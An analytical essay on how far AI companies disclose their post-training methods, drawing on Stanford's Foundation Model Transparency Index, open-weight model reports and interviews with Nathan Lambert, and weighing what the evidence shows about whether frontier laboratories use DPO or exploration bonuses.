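Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compiles what developers disclose about their flagship models. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3, OpenAI's flagship in May 2025. When asked about the stages of training, OpenAI said little more than that it had scaled up reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude, and the objective of each stage is listed as "Not disclosed." OpenAI's system card, a safety document published with the model, adds that the o-series learns through "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought." It also gives some aims of post-training, such as refusing to identify a person from an image, but does not explain how OpenAI trained for them.

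Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is about as sparse on these points. For Claude 4, Anthropic lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. It says each stage has numerous objectives but doesn't list them all. o3 almost certainly learned from fresh samples, since reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own responses. But neither company names an algorithm or mentions a KL penalty when describing its training stages.

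CRFM's scorers add that Anthropic described its training in earlier publications but did not make clear whether those descriptions apply to Claude 4. The weekly updates of 2022 are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic trained its models in 2025, though they are good evidence of its practice at the time.

Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave Google no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. All these disclosures concern models that were flagships in May 2025, so they can't show how the three companies train newer models.

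### How the index scores training methods

The index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information that it discloses adequately. Two members of the team score each answer independently. In 2025, they agreed on 89.4% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. The 13 companies could then reply, which raised their totals by an average of 9.7 points. The scores therefore partly measure how much effort a company puts into answering.

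Three of the 100 points concern training methods:

| Point | What earns it | What the company can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | A clear and complete description of every stage | The algorithm used in each stage |
| Objectives | The purpose, loss function or measured effect of each stage | The loss function, if it gives the purpose instead |
| Code | Code with which others can train and run the model | The code that it used itself |

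OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 scored zero on all three. About half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, a smaller share than in earlier editions, and only IBM released training code. The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but 55 of the 100 questions were new and the team made others stricter. The questions about methods changed little, so the decline in those scores is more likely to be real, although four of the companies were new to the index.

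Even full marks on the index would leave the main questions about preference theory open. One of its sample answers on objectives is "RLHF aligns model outputs with human preference judgments." A company could give that answer whether it used PPO or DPO, and with or without a KL penalty.

The total score is an even poorer guide to what outsiders know about post-training. DeepSeek scored only 32 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), yet it had published the sequence of stages behind R1: imitation of a starter set of examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning, imitation of selected outputs, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Microsoft and NVIDIA declined to submit reports and Zhipu AI didn't respond, but all three have published outlines of their 2026 post-training recipes.

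### Why companies withhold their methods

Anthropic says it keeps its training code, computing power and costs secret "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." It adds that publishing its organization chart could be a security risk for employees who work on sensitive parts of the model.

The commercial argument for secrecy is strong for post-training, because a rival can copy a loss function in a few lines of code but can't copy a data center from a description. The legal argument is weaker. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, but such lawsuits give companies little reason to hide an algorithm. A detailed account of safety training might help people get around it, but the name of an optimizer probably wouldn't.

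Wan and colleagues argue that such pressures can't be the whole explanation, because companies that face them behave very differently. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources and methods behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM also reported that about $2 million of the roughly $10 million it spent on an 8-billion-parameter Granite model went to post-training and related experiments. This shows that disclosure is possible, but doing the same might still harm OpenAI, since IBM has less to lose by describing a small model for businesses.

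### How much open-weight reports reveal

Secrecy matters less if other developers publish enough. Lambert and Timbers could compare recipes from nine developers, ranging from InstructGPT in 2022 to Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. But their survey includes only InstructGPT from OpenAI and no models from Anthropic or Google. Their only claim about the closed recipes of 2024 is that they used many stages of RLHF, and they cite no source for it.

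The open reports have gaps too. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, said in November 2024 that Meta's report on Llama 3 outlines the method but leaves out the data and many of the details (The Cognitive Revolution, *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*). Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

Open recipes may also differ from closed ones because their builders work under different conditions. Lambert estimated that the Tülu 3 team had 10 to 20 people and the Llama 3 team had hundreds. His team could train on answers from GPT-4, whereas Meta had to build its own 405-billion-parameter model before it had a comparable teacher. The Tülu team also neglected multi-turn conversations, which matter more to a company with a chat product.

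The largest difference Lambert described is in preference data. He said closed laboratories pay people to compare responses, which the Allen Institute can't afford to do, so his team uses a language model as the judge. He quoted John Schulman, who had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, as saying that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while a model's judgments have low noise and high bias.

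Random mistakes tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, so a laboratory with a large budget can reduce their effect by buying more labels. Collecting more judgments from the same model, however, reproduces that model's biases more precisely. Zephyr's success with DPO on data that GPT-4 had rated is therefore weak evidence of how DPO would perform on a large set of human comparisons. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA have far more engineers and computing power than most open builders, so their recipes are probably a better guide to closed ones, though this is also an inference from similar circumstances.

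### Citations, agreement and ablations

Even a detailed report can mislead about where an idea came from. The Tülu 3 paper, for example, credits length-normalized DPO to different papers in different places. Researchers also often cite related work as a courtesy or because they expect reviewers to ask for it, and a reference added after the experiments looks the same as one that prompted them. A citation is stronger evidence of influence when the developer also borrowed a specific detail, as Meta did with Llama 3's imitation term, whose form came from Pang and colleagues.

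Citations can also miss the real source of an idea. Lambert told The Cognitive Revolution that the idea for Tülu 3's RLVR stage came from one person, whom the paper thanks in its acknowledgments. The reference list does not show this origin. If ideas often spread this way, citations understate the influence of personal advice relative to that of papers.

Agreement between two recipes is even easier to misread. In the same interview, Lambert bet that parts of Tülu 3 would resemble the next Llama. Five months later, Meta described an online reinforcement-learning stage for Llama 4 that Llama 3 lacked. Lambert had also said that Meta was already expanding beyond imitation and DPO, so the two teams were probably moving in the same direction independently. Someone who knew only the two publication dates might instead conclude that Meta had followed Tülu 3.

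An ablation, in which a team changes or removes one part of a recipe and measures the effect, is good evidence that the part works, but not of why the team thought to test it. Tülu 3's ablation on the model's own responses agreed with the theory of online data, but Lambert's account suggests the idea came from elsewhere. His team wanted to figure out publicly what large laboratories were already doing, and he likened the team's method to a diagram in Meta's Llama 3 report. The choice still counts as convergent with the theory, but Meta's example is the more likely inspiration.

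Published ablations are also a small selection of the tests a team runs. Lambert estimated that his team trained about 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters while developing Tülu 3, but the published comparison of preference losses lists about a dozen runs. A theoretical method that failed an early trial may leave no record, even though the team took it seriously enough to try it.

### What people in the field report

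Interviews can supply some of this missing history, but their reliability depends on how close the speaker was to the work. Lambert has first-hand knowledge of Tülu 3. His claims about closed laboratories come from conversations with people he usually doesn't name, who may be free to discuss only some of their work. In the 2024 interview, he mentioned "murmurs" that many big laboratories were using reinforcement learning on verifiable outputs. In its later description of o3, OpenAI confirmed that it used large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't say how it calculated the reward.

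Speakers also have interests. Lambert said openly that the Allen Institute needs to build good models to make the case for open-source AI. This is a reason to be more careful with broad comparisons between open and closed laboratories, which outsiders can't check, but not to doubt his account of Tülu 3, for which the team released data as well as a paper.

The evidence can also be out of date. In December 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that leading RLHF laboratories clearly kept reward-model training separate from policy training, "based on many conversations." He may well have been right, but DPO was only about six months old and Meta had not yet released Llama 3, so his remark can't show what those laboratories did with DPO afterward.

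### Two claims about frontier laboratories

These weaknesses affect the claim that frontier laboratories do not use DPO. The claim is false if Meta counts as a frontier laboratory, because its published recipes for Llama 3 and Llama 4 both include DPO. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the evidence for the claim is mostly hearsay: Lambert's remark about reward models, his late-2023 statement that he had heard of no commercial model trained with DPO, and his report of an unnamed company that had tried DPO and decided against it.

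The three statements wouldn't establish the claim even if they were all accurate. A laboratory can train a separate reward model and still use DPO. Meta did both for Llama 3, using the reward model to select responses for the imitation stage and then applying DPO. OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning for o3 doesn't rule out an earlier DPO stage either, since Olmo 3 had both. The disclosures for o3 and Claude 4 therefore don't show whether either model was trained with DPO.

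A contrasting claim is that frontier laboratories use exploration methods derived from theory, such as XPO's bonus for unfamiliar responses. Supporting it would require evidence that a laboratory deliberately rewards exploration and that it took the method from the theory. Rewarding exploration would not be enough by itself, since DAPO's higher clipping limit also encouraged variety but did not come from the theory. The closed laboratories' disclosures about o3 and Claude 4 establish neither point. The recipes for Llama 3, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 4 describe no bonus like XPO's.

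How much such silence means depends on how likely a developer would have been to report the method. Let $q$ be the probability, before reading a report, that the developer uses a method, and let $d$ be the probability that the report would mention it if so. If the report does not mention it, the probability of use becomes

$$\frac{q\,(1-d)}{1 - q\,d}$$

Suppose that $q$ is 50%. With a detailed report for which $d$ is 90%, silence lowers the probability of use to 9%. With a brief system card for which $d$ is 2%, silence lowers it only to 49%. These values are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. Ettinger and colleagues list seven changes they made to GRPO for Olmo 3, so they would probably have mentioned an exploration bonus if they had used one. Anthropic describes all of Claude 4's post-training in one sentence, so the omission of XPO is almost no evidence that Anthropic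 doesn't use it.
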